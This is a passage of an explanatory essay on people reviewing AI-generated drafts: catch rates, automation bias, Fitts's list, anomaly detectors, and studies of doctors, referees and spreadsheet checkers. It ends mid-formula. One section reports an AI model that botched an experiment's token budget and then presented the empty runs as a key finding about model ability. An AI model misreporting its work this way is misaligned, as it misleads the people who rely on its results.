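# Human review of automated drafts: what people catch, what they miss, and how to design the approval step

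## How drafting by machine and approval by people works

In human review of automated drafts, software produces a draft and a person, the reviewer, approves, corrects or rejects it before it takes effect. A draft is any output that waits for this decision, such as a letter, a figure to be entered in a database, a piece of code, or an action like deleting a folder. Such graded divisions of work between people and machines are much older than today's language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, traces them to a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remotely operated undersea machines.

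Organisations keep a person in the approval step for several reasons. Sometimes a rule requires it. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) counts more than forty US government policies that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. Sometimes the organisation wants somebody to answer for the outcome. There is also an economic argument that people can notice at low cost when something looks wrong, while a machine with the same ability would be expensive to build. How far that holds probably depends on the job.

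### Three reviewers at work

A patient writes to her doctor through a hospital's online portal. A language model connected to the medical record drafts a reply, and the doctor sees the message and the draft together. In one version of the software, the doctor can start from the draft or from a blank reply, but cannot send the draft directly. Doctors receive many such messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a single rural health system.

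In an example from Patient Care Online (2026), a 32-year-old woman taking medication for acid reflux reported persistent nausea. The automated draft suggested a change of diet, but the physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. Every sentence in such a draft can be true, so a doctor who only proofreads it will not notice the missing question.

Doctors also ignore drafts, and an ignored draft is harder to interpret than a rejected one. The draft may have been bad, or the message may not have needed an answer. At a large health system in New York City, the software drafted an answer to every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reported that overall use of the drafts by 75 health professionals was 19.4%.

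The second case is a programmer who gives a task to a coding agent, a language model that writes code and runs commands on a computer. Claude Code, the agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a Manual mode in which it waits for the user's approval before most file edits, commands and network connections, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. The programmer reads a line or two and presses a key. The effect of that approval depends on things the approval prompt may not show, such as which files are in the folder and whether anyone has a copy of them.

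Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026, the company began changing the default so that a second AI model reviews each action instead of the developer. This second model is an automated checker, meaning a rule, program or AI model that examines drafts for defects. Anthropic still recommends that developers review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

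In the simplest case, software extracts a number from a company report, and a clerk confirms it before it enters a database. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) built a screen for this task. At the top is a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 emissions are the indirect ones along a company's value chain, such as those from business travel.) Below it are a question asking whether the statement is correct and then the table from the report. The reviewer clicks "Correct" or "Incorrect" and, in one version of the task, types the right value if the figure is wrong. The bottom of the screen lists the rules for a valid figure, for instance that it must cover the whole company and be an absolute amount in tonnes.

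The clerk, the developer and the doctor all approve a draft with much the same click, but the evidence they need to judge it is not equally easy to get. The clerk has nearly all of it on one screen. The developer may have to open another window to learn what a command would destroy. The doctor needs the patient's history and her own training, and some of the information she needs may not exist until she asks for it.

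### Review before, during and after the effect

All three reviewers decide before a draft takes effect, which is the strictest form of review. A defect that the reviewer catches therefore harms no one. But every draft has to wait for approval, and somebody has to review even the sound ones.

People don't have to approve each step separately. Users of Anthropic's agents can set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so an agent can, for example, read a calendar freely but wait for approval before sending an invitation. Users can also approve a whole plan at the start and intervene later, according to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*.

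In monitoring, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can step in. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish the user as approver, who signs off consequential actions, from the user as observer, who can read activity logs and whose only control is an emergency off-switch. Plenty of real use falls between the two. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four coding sessions in parallel and checks in when needed, but goes back to approving items one at a time when the work touches other teams. People seem to move towards monitoring as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent proceed without checking each action, but also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual.

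Monitoring only protects against harm that unfolds slowly enough for someone to stop it. For example, a person can stop an agent that is halfway through the wrong folder, but not an email that has already been sent.

In an audit, a reviewer closely examines a sample of work that has already taken effect to find the errors that got through. This doesn't help people who received incorrect letters unless the company writes to them again, but it lets the company estimate how many defects are in the work nobody sampled. Claude Code has a similar setting, though without the sampling, in which the agent edits files immediately and the developer reads the changes afterwards. This is reasonable when an edit is easy to undo, but it would be a poor way to handle payments.

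The phrase "human in the loop" blurs these distinctions. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, found it used for three things: AI that assists people, AI that hands over to them at key moments, and people who check its finished work. Lawyers and engineers often say that people are "in" the loop when they take part in a decision, "on" it when they oversee the process, and "off" it when the process runs without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues use "in the loop" for anyone involved in a particular decision made together with an algorithm. They deliberately do not require that the person be effective, so someone who approves everything unread still counts. This definition seems right, since it leaves open whether the review accomplishes anything.

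### Counting what a reviewer catches

Measuring how well review works requires a few defined terms. A defect is an error that would lead the draft's owner to send the draft back if they knew about it. The owner is whoever is responsible for the result, such as the insurer whose name is on the letter. The defect rate is the share of drafts that contain a defect before review. The catch rate is the share of defective drafts that the reviewer stops or corrects. A missed defect is a defect that remains after approval, and a false rejection is a sound draft that the reviewer rejects or wrongly changes.

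Insurance Journal's *Teach Insurance Teams to Explain AI-Assisted Work to Clients* (2026) gives a good example of a defective draft, made up for training. A customer asks whether the policy covers storm damage to a building. In the AI-written reply, the claim is approved, the deductible (the part of the loss the customer pays) is $1,000, and payment will arrive next week. But nobody has decided the claim, the deductible in the policy summary is $5,000, and the payment date is invented. A reviewer can find the wrong deductible by checking the policy summary. To catch the invented payment date, she would have to notice that no document supports it.

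Suppose an insurer's system drafts 1,000 letters like this a day and 30 of them contain a defect, a defect rate of 3%. These numbers are invented, but the volume is modest for the industry. Allstate, a large American insurer, sends customers 50,000 messages a day with help from generative AI, according to *How Allstate's CIO is leaning on gen AI* (Kell, 2025). People there still made the decisions, but the company's chief information officer expected to eventually let AI hold the conversation and "have the human in the background".

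Let the insurer's reviewer catch 60% of the defective letters and wrongly reject 2% of the sound ones. (At a minute a letter, 1,000 letters take nearly seventeen hours to read, so "the reviewer" is really a small team with these average rates.) Each letter then falls into one of four cells:

| | Letter contains a defect (30) | Letter is sound (970) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | Missed defect: 12 | Correct approval: about 951 |
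| **Reviewer rejects or changes** | Caught defect: 18 | False rejection: about 19 |

Beck and colleagues use the same grid under other names, with "undercorrection" for a missed defect and "overcorrection" for a false rejection.

Customers now receive 12 defective letters a day where they would have received 30, provided that the corrections are themselves right. But the reviewer has rejected about 37 letters to achieve this, and about 19 of those had nothing wrong with them. Roughly half of all rejections are mistaken. This looks like the record of a careless reviewer, and yet she is wrong about only one sound letter in fifty. There are simply so many sound letters that a small error rate among them yields as many rejections as a decent catch rate among the few bad ones. If *d* is the defect rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of sound drafts that the reviewer wrongly rejects, the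 mistaken share of rejections is

$$\frac{f(1-d)}{f(1-d)+c\,d}$$

which here comes to 0.0194 / (0.0194 + 0.018), or 52%. With the same reviewer and a worse drafting system, one with defects in 10% of letters, the figure falls to 23%. With a much better system, at 0.3%, it rises to 92%. The last figure assumes that the reviewer's own rates stay put as defects become rare, which may be generous to her.

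Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well review works. The reviewer makes the right decision on about 969 letters out of 1,000, while a colleague who approves every letter without reading it is right on about 970 and catches no errors.

The catch rate is misleading on its own, because a reviewer can push it to 100% by rejecting everything. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on measuring attention, criticizes research that reports only how many targets people detect, because that figure mixes the ability to tell good from bad with a readiness to raise the alarm. A review step needs counts of both catches and false rejections, along with some judgment of how bad each kind of mistake is, since a false promise of payment and an unnecessary rewrite are not equally bad.

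The insurer's log records whether each draft was approved, but not whether it was good. It shows about 963 approvals and 37 rejections, without distinguishing the 12 bad approvals from the 951 good ones. The 97% approval rate in Claude Code has the same limitation. Anthropic interprets the high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, which may well be true, but a flawless reviewer would also approve 97% of drafts if 3% of them were defective.

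### Three ways for attention to fail

Research on reviewers often uses three terms for lapses of attention, which writers often confuse. Automation bias is following a machine's suggestion instead of looking at the evidence oneself. Complacency is checking a machine less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, because it is usually right. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare events the longer one watches for them.

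The letter with the wrong deductible shows how they differ. A reviewer with automation bias reads "$1,000", accepts it as the answer, and doesn't open the policy summary. This can happen on the first letter she ever reviews, since all it takes is a suggestion on the screen. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues, in a discussion of hiring software. The definition divides the resulting errors into omission errors, where people fail to notice a problem that the machine did not flag, and commission errors, where they follow the machine when it is wrong.

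A complacent reviewer checks less often once the system has built up a record of correct work. She may open the policy summary for every letter at first, but for only one in ten after a few hundred correct letters. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* uses a stricter definition, which counts reduced checking as complacency only if it leads to failures. Some reduction is sensible, because a system that errs once in a million letters needs less checking than one that errs once in thirty.

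People miss more the longer they work at a task, even when no machine is advising them. Because of this effect, called the vigilance decrement, a reviewer may open the summary every time and still fail to notice, late in the afternoon, that the two figures disagree. Mackworth first reported it in people watching a clock hand for rare irregularities in its movement.

In practice, fatigue, complacency and automation bias overlap. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the end of a shift among the conditions for complacency, though that sounds at least as much like fatigue. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review, proposed a single model for complacency and automation bias, which others had mostly treated separately. The distinctions still matter when fixing a review step, because the remedies probably differ. Shorter shifts, for example,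 might help a tired reviewer but do little for one who never opens the policy summary.

### Two questions for the designer

Crootof and colleagues argue that anyone setting up a review step must first decide what the reviewer is for, and they find that this decision is often missing from the law. A reviewer might be there to correct errors, to take responsibility, or just to slow the process down, and each role has different requirements. A reviewer expected to catch wrong deductibles needs the policy summary, time to open it and the authority to hold the letter. An insurer that only wants a signature can do without these, but it should not then expect the 18 catches.

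The other question is whether people will still review as the designer asked by the thousandth draft. Feng and colleagues leave open how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping", and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the slide towards it approval fatigue. About one in 33 of the letters the insurer's reviewer sees is defective, so by the thousandth draft she has seen about 970 with nothing wrong in them.

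## Whether people detect anomalies more cheaply than machines

The insurer pays its reviewer to read 970 correct letters a day because it hopes she will notice what is wrong with the other 30. She often notices anomalies, which are things that don't fit what is normal for the case, whether or not anyone foresaw them. Anomalies and defects overlap only partly. A letter that quotes a deductible of $50,000 looks odd, but some customers may have such a policy. The false deductible of $1,000 looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know that this customer's deductible is $5,000.

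The argument for giving this job to a person has four premises:

1. Some defects are of kinds that nobody foresaw.
2. A person who understands the case notices misfits as a by-product of reading, without anyone telling her what to look for.
3. A machine needs either a rule for each kind of error or a model of what is normal, and somebody has to tune that model so that it doesn't raise too many false alarms. Many models also give an answer where a person would be puzzled.
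4. Machines are cheap at drafting.

Therefore machines should draft and people should approve.

Unforeseen defects certainly exist. An insurer can write a rule against promising payment on an undecided claim, but it will probably think of that rule only after sending a letter that makes such a promise. The rest of the argument is less certain, and the conclusion might not follow even if all four premises were true.

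### Fitts's list and its critics

Dividing work by who does each task better is an old method. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on the future of air traffic control that listed eleven statements comparing people with the machines of the day. De Winter and Dodou (2011) reprint the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. According to six of the statements, people are better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgement. According to the other five, machines are better at responding quickly and with force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively (which includes calculation), and doing many things at once.

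Engineers later nicknamed the Fitts list MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". A 1997 review found that it was still the most widely used technique for dividing tasks between people and machines.

An approval step combines work that Fitts's list assigns to people with work it assigns to machines. Noticing a misfit takes pattern perception, induction and judgement, which are on the human side of the list, and this seems to support the argument for human approval. But reading a thousand similar letters a day is repetitive, routine work, which is on the machine side. According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), engineers in Fitts's tradition wanted people to perform as reliably as the machines they were compared to, and used training, design and automation to achieve this. Human approval involves a similar tension, because reviewers are needed for abilities that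 machines lack but are given a job that rewards working like a machine.

Fitts and his co-authors warned that their list might not last, because "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Some entries are now out of date, such as the claim that people are better than machines at storing large amounts of information.

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, made a deeper criticism that would apply even to an up-to-date list. They argued that dividing tasks this way cannot work, because automating a task also changes what the remaining people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask instead how people and machines can "get along together."

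When a clerk wrote each of the insurer's letters herself, she had to open the policy summary to find the deductible and look up the claim to learn what to tell the customer. If nobody had decided the claim, she found out even if she wasn't looking for errors. Her noticing was a by-product of writing the letter and took no extra work. Once software writes the letter, she can approve it without opening the summary or the claim. Opening them becomes extra work that she does only to check the letter. So the second premise is about people who are doing the work, but the conclusion has them only review it.

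Bainbridge (1983) warned in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process can expand the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. The operator in such plants usually remained responsible for abnormal conditions, much as a reviewer in an approval step is responsible for abnormal drafts. In law, Crootof and colleagues describe a "MABA-MABA trap", in which policymakers respond to worries about what an algorithm cannot do by adding a person to the decision, which creates problems that neither the person nor the algorithm had alone.

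De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a theory that explains which tasks people have automated, but they don't think engineers should use it as a recipe. In their view, it captures the main pattern, that people automate a task when the machine does it better. They also point out that the 1951 report itself raised many of the problems that Bainbridge made famous. This seems a fair defence of Fitts, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to derive a review step from a list of strengths. Other critics noted that the list ignores tasks that neither people nor machines do well. Finding three bad letters in a hundred, without knowing in advance what is wrong with them, may be one of those tasks.

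### What people notice at a glance

People take in a lot very quickly. After seeing a photograph for less than a quarter of a second, they can usually name the kind of scene, pick out a few large objects and say whether there is an animal in it. Psychologists call this first impression the gist. Experts form a similar impression of material in their own field. Radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second can tell abnormal from normal at better than chance, although they can't reliably locate the abnormality.

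The psychologist Gary Klein collected many accounts of experts who sensed an anomaly before they could explain it. In the best-known one, a fire lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had less effect than he expected, the living room was too hot, and the fire was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing what was wrong. Soon afterwards the floor collapsed, because the fire had been in the basement.

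This comes close to supporting the second premise, because nobody had told the lieutenant to look out for basement fires. But people in interviews of this kind describe the occasions when the feeling turned out to be right, so we can't learn from them how often commanders pulled crews out unnecessarily or sensed nothing when there was a real danger. The lieutenant was also in the middle of the job. He had sprayed water on the fire and expected a particular result, so he could tell when it didn't happen. A reviewer who opens a finished letter may have no such expectation to compare it with.

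People do less well in experiments on odd scenes. Greene, Botros and colleagues (2015), in *What you see is what you expect*, collected 50 photographs of improbable events, such as a press conference held underwater, and paired each with an ordinary photograph similar in style and structure. Ten people each saw 50 pictures, half of them improbable, for 24 to 506 milliseconds per picture, and typed everything they had seen. Other people then graded the descriptions against the pictures.

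People described improbable scenes worse than ordinary ones, which suggests that they don't notice oddity right away. Their descriptions averaged 1.45 out of 4 for improbable scenes and 1.88 for ordinary ones, and they mentioned 22% of the objects in the improbable scenes against 31% in the others. They also added details that weren't there. Even after observers had seen the pictures for half a second, only nine of the 50 improbable ones got a description that earned full marks for conveying what was odd. In later experiments, Greene and colleagues found that people needed a remarkably long look before they could reliably call an improbable scene unusual, and that they were worse at detecting such scenes in visual noise.

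How much this matters for reviewers depends on how long they look. When people saw a picture for half a second, the difference in how many objects they mentioned was no longer significant. When one of the researchers described the pictures after looking for as long as he liked, graders rated his descriptions of odd and ordinary scenes about equally. So people can see what is odd if they take the time to look. But the results suggest that oddities aren't obvious at a glance, and a reviewer who approves a draft every few seconds is relying on something like a glance.

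Looking for longer doesn't always help, though. *In Plain Sight* (Fernandez, 2017) describes research in which 60 people searched computer-generated scenes for ordinary objects such as a toothbrush or a parking meter. They missed the object more often when it was the wrong size for the scene, including when it was enormous. Eye-tracking showed that some of them had looked straight at it. They knew what they were looking for, which should have made their task easier than a reviewer's.

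A deep neural network (a program that learns to recognise patterns from many examples) did not have this trouble with giant objects, but on real photographs it reported far more objects that weren't there than people did. For example, it mistook a computer keyboard for a mobile phone because the shapes are similar. A person would rule that out at once because the keyboard was much bigger than the hands nearby. Miguel Eckstein, the psychologist who led the research, thinks both results arise because people use what they know about a scene to ignore unlikely candidates. This saves time and prevents false alarms, but occasionally makes people miss an object that is the wrong size, such as a giant toothbrush.

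All of this research used pictures, but something similar happens when people read text, as most reviewers do. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Moses fits the general idea closely enough that they don't notice the error.

The second premise is therefore too broad. People notice misfits without instruction when they know the case well, have time, and have formed their own expectations. Otherwise, knowing what is normal can make them miss a misfit, because they see or read what they expected. Detection also varies a good deal with the kind of error. Noticing a wrong fact that sounds plausible is very different from noticing a garbled sentence.

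### What a machine registers as new

Part of the third premise has long been out of date. Outlier detection is mature and takes few resources when a draft consists of a few numbers. The program learns the usual range of the data and flags values far outside it. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, illustrate this with measurements of iris flowers. A program trained on only two species will easily flag a third, because its petals are much shorter. Without a rule about units, a program could also flag a company's emissions figure that is a thousand times last year's, which is what happens when software records kilograms as tonnes.

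Images are harder, and Dietterich and Guyer tried to work out what image detectors respond to when they seem to notice something new. The detectors they studied start from a network that sorts pictures into known classes. The network turns a picture into a list of numbers *z*, each of which measures how strongly some learned feature is present, such as fur or a wheel. For each known class *k*, it then adds up the features using a set of weights *w*:

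$$\ell_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\, z_j$$

The network's answer is the class with the highest total. If that total is low, the detector flags the picture as probably belonging to no known class. This method performs about as well as more elaborate ones.

Dietterich and Guyer hypothesize that such a detector responds to the absence of familiar features, not to the presence of new ones. A picture of an unfamiliar animal would get a low score because it has few of the features the network has learned. In one of their tests, pictures from known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, while pictures from new classes activated about six. In another, they trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs and boats, and showed it seven it had not learned, including cats and buses. For the picture with the strongest novelty signal, about 83% of the drop in score came from the absence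 of familiar features.

If anomaly detectors for text work the same way, which Dietterich and Guyer did not test, they will catch some kinds of defect well and miss nearly all of others. They would flag a letter cut off halfway, because it lacks the usual closing, but miss the letter with the invented payment date, which has everything a normal letter has plus one false sentence. Unfamiliar content is easy to miss when enough of what surrounds it is familiar, and the people in the scene experiments made a comparable mistake when they filled in familiar details.

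Detectors are also as hard to tune as the premise suggests. In an image test that Dietterich and Guyer reproduce, the detector scored a picture from a new class as more novel than one from a known class about 88% of the time. Suppose a detector separated the insurer's defective letters from the sound ones equally well, with the scores for each group following bell curves of the same width. To catch 18 of the 30 defective letters, as the reviewer does, it would also have to flag about 80 of the 970 sound ones, whereas the reviewer wrongly rejects about 19. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but let more defective letters through.

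### Language models as checkers

Large language models have changed the third premise more than better outlier detection has. An insurer can give a model the letter, the policy summary and the claim file, and ask in plain English whether the documents support every statement in the letter. That one instruction covers the wrong deductible, the invented payment date, the undecided claim and errors nobody at the insurer has thought of. The insurer doesn't have to write a rule for each kind of error or collect thousands of normal letters.

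AI companies rely on such checkers in their own products. In a trial of Claude Code, an automated checker did better than the people who had been approving actions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex normally uses automatic review too, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). In a test with tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the model avoided unintended consequences better with the default protections on. Those protections also include a confirmation policy, so the result doesn't show how much the automatic reviewer contributed.

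The third premise survives only in the claim that models give an answer where a person would be puzzled. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the research group Epoch AI, which has been giving leading models its employees' tasks and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do. A human researcher who saw a fifth of the runs come back empty would probably have suspected the set-up first.

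Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models a month later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

Both weaknesses would matter in a checker. A checker has to distinguish the few anomalies that change the outcome from the many that don't, which is similar to picking out a key finding. And if it favours its own output, it is a poor judge of drafts by the same model. This bias extends to other models in the same family and remains when researchers account for real differences in quality. An organisation that drafts with one model would therefore do well to check the drafts with another company's model.

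Still, the failed pilot experiment does not show that models cannot notice a wrong deductible. Epoch tested models on doing open-ended research, and checking a letter against a policy summary is a much narrower task. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks. They also removed basic chart-making from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

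The same studies complicate the fourth premise, that machines draft cheaply. A draft costs very little to produce, but finding and fixing the mistakes in a bad one takes a lot of work. The best models in Epoch's October test met 65% of the requirements on average, and Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of that work if an employee had submitted it. Similarly, in results from July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best AI agent matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of freelance projects, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. That figure has risen quickly from 2.5% when the benchmark came out. The premise probably holds for short letters and data entry, where today's models are already good.

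### Three meanings of "cheap"

Much of the disagreement about this argument comes from the word "cheap", which covers three separate advantages.

One advantage of human reviewers is that they need no set-up. A person can start reviewing letters this afternoon, while a traditional error detector needs weeks of somebody's time before it checks anything. The person's expertise also took time to build. The doctor who thought to ask about pregnancy had years of medical training, but the hospital had already hired her to treat patients and doesn't pay for that training again when she reads a draft.

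Another is a low cost for each item, and here people are at a clear disadvantage. If a checker costs *S* to set up and *m* for each draft, and a person costs *h* for each draft, the checker becomes cheaper after

$$n = \frac{S}{h-m}$$

drafts. Suppose that a minute of the reviewer's time costs the insurer 50 cents, that an automated check costs one cent, and that a rule-based checker costs $20,000 to build. (All three numbers are invented.) The checker pays for itself after about 41,000 letters, which the insurer sends in 41 days. A small office that sends ten letters a day would need more than 4,000 days, and should obviously use a person. But if a language model brings the set-up down to $500, the insurer recovers it in about a day and the small office in a little over 100 days. Most of that $500 would probably go on finding out whether the checker works.

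The old claim that people notice anomalies with less effort than machines was largely about set-up, and language models have removed most of that difference. However, the formula applies only if the person and the checker catch the same defects. Often they don't, because the person may still know things about the case that nobody gave the machine.

Some of that knowledge is easy to pass on. If a checker misses an incorrect deductible because it wasn't given the policy summary, the insurer can attach the summary. Other knowledge isn't written down. A developer may remember that a folder with a dull name holds the only copy of a colleague's results, and a doctor may remember that a particular patient usually isn't fine when she says she is. In these cases a person can notice an anomaly that no checker could find, because the draft is consistent with the files and neither shows the problem.

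The strongest argument for human approval is that some reviewers know things that aren't written down. A patient's own doctor has this knowledge. A member of an insurer's review team who knows the customer only from the letter and the file has no more context than an automated checker given the same documents. An organisation that moves approval from people who know the cases to a central team saves money on each item but loses this knowledge.

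### Reasons that do not depend on detection

Even if a machine caught more defects at a lower price, an organisation might still want a person to approve its drafts. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles a person can play in a decision, and correcting the machine is only one. They divide that role into correcting errors, correcting bias, and adjusting a decision when the general rule doesn't fit the situation. Such adjustments depend on context that a doctor or developer may have and an automated checker may lack.

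A person in a resilience role keeps things going, or stops them, when the system fails. This role also depends on noticing trouble, but of a different sort. A reviewer who misses most wrong deductibles might still be worth having if she notices that every letter is addressed to the same customer.

Most of the other roles depend much less on the reviewer's catch rate. A person in an accountability role answers for the outcome, and one in a justificatory role can give reasons for it. A dignitary role exists because people may feel that a machine alone should not decide something important about them. Someone whose claim an insurer refuses may want a person to have considered it, even if the answer would have been the same. In a friction role, the person slows the process down, which gives others time to object. Crootof and colleagues also describe stand-in roles, where the person represents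 human values or shows that somebody has acted on a concern; "warm body" roles, which preserve jobs; and interface roles, which help affected people deal with the system.

These reasons would still hold if automated checkers improved, but some of them don't require anyone to read the drafts. If the insurer wants friction, delaying each refusal by a day might work as well. If it wants to treat customers with respect, a person who can talk to them would do more than one who clicks "approve" on their letters. Accountability is the hardest to separate from detection. A reviewer who has one minute for a letter and cannot open the claim file can sign it, but it would be unfair to blame her for an error she had no real chance of finding.

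## Which errors reviewers catch and which they miss

Reviewers are much more likely to catch some kinds of error than others. The emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues is useful here because all participants judged the same figures and the researchers knew what was wrong with each one.

### Ten emissions figures

The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people for short tasks. Each person judged ten figures presented as an AI's work, but the researchers had prepared them by hand, imitating errors that language models had made on similar reports. Only the last seven figures counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

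People corrected 82% of the spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong table cell, which belonged to another year or type of emissions. But they corrected only 31% of the figures that broke the rules for a valid figure, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

Lack of knowledge also led people to reject a correct figure from a BlackBerry report. Judging it required knowing that companies can count the emissions from their electricity in two ways, by the contracts they have signed or by the average of the local grid. Seventy-nine percent of people wrongly rejected the figure.

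Overall, people judged about two-thirds of the seven figures correctly. Somebody who clicked "Incorrect" every time without reading would have scored 57%.

People didn't seem to slow down when a figure was wrong. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on right ones. These averages could hide a difference, for instance if people rejected obvious typos quickly and spent longer on subtler errors.

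Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the task, including whether people who clicked "Incorrect" then had to type the right value. Those who had to type flagged fewer figures, so they missed more defects but made fewer false rejections. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a direct comparison (68% against 66%, p = 0.028), but no different in a regression that adjusted for factors such as age, attitudes to AI and time spent. The abstract of the version in *Harvard Data Science Review* mentions only that people made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. The extra typing didn't make people less accurate overall, but it made them more reluctant to say that something was wrong, which makes it a bad choice wherever a missed defect does more harm than an unnecessary rewrite.

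The researchers also made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, which had no meaningful effect on how people judged the other seven. People may have already held firm views about AI, or they may have judged each figure separately. Three figures are too few to show how seeing hundreds of sound drafts affects a reviewer.

Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate tenth, but this made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, and it couldn't give people knowledge they lacked.

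Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The sceptics among them caught more errors, made more false rejections and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues conclude that enthusiasts rely on AI too much. They may be right, but most of the seven figures were wrong, which gave suspicious reviewers an advantage. Where only 3% of drafts are defective, most of the drafts a suspicious reviewer doubts will be sound, and her advantage in accuracy could easily disappear.

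### Doctors, referees and spreadsheet inspectors

Most of the Prolific participants had no special knowledge of emissions, and they judged one figure at a time. Professionals know more, but they usually review whole documents where any part might be wrong.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-written replies to patients. Four replies contained serious errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

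At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error. Depending on the error, seven to nine of them sent the reply unedited. Only one doctor caught all four errors, yet 15 believed afterwards that the drafts were safe to use.

These doctors had the training to recognise ketoacidosis, but only five flagged it. More surprisingly, most of them missed the misspelt medicine name. They may have been reading to see whether the reply answered the patient's question, and a typo doesn't affect that. The experiment was small, and the patients were fictitious, so a doctor who already knows the patient might do better.

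Journal referees are asked to find what is wrong with a manuscript. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) tested 607 referees of the BMJ, a medical journal, with three manuscripts. The researchers had inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the manuscripts had already passed peer review before the researchers weakened them. On average, the referees found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first manuscript, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% overall.

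The share of errors a reviewer finds differs from her chance of catching a flawed draft. A referee who finds three of nine serious flaws in a manuscript can reject it without looking for the rest. If she had an independent 30% chance of noticing each flaw, she would notice at least one 96% of the time. With the same 30% chance, the reviewer of a letter with a single wrong figure would miss it 70% of the time.

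The referees did best on biased randomisation, where the method of assigning patients to treatments favours one group. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Referees did particularly badly on errors about the context of the study. This may be partly because referees of medical trials know to check the randomisation but have no routine check for mistakes about context. They also seem to have difficulty spotting missing information. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

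Spreadsheet inspectors do better. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, counts nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, who found an average of 60% of the errors. The same people would probably get 95% to 99% of cells right when building a spreadsheet. People are much better at avoiding errors than at finding them afterwards, which is a drawback of any process that moves them from writing to reviewing.

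Reviewers catch some types of error far more often than others. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, report results from Warren Anderson, who gave 65 experienced spreadsheet users a sheet with 15 planted errors. The users found 58% of the formulas that left out a variable but only 15% of the numbers stored as text. A number stored as text looks like any other number, but the spreadsheet may leave it out of a total. Checking software found this error 82% of the time because it reads the format directly.

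Aurigemma and Panko suspected that planted errors are unrealistically easy for software to find, so they used 97 errors that business students had made naturally while building 44 spreadsheets. Other students inspected the spreadsheets and found 69% of the execution errors, where the author had the right idea but entered it wrongly, but only 48% of the planning errors, where the idea itself was wrong. A planning error may leave nothing odd on the sheet, since the formula does what its author intended. Two checking programs of the time usefully flagged errors in only five of 970 opportunities, but these programs were much less capable than a language model with access to the original instructions.

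Adding reviewers helps, but less than one might hope. In an experiment that *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) describes, individuals found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and groups of three found 83%. If three people each had an independent chance *c* of finding an error, the chance that at least one of them found it would be

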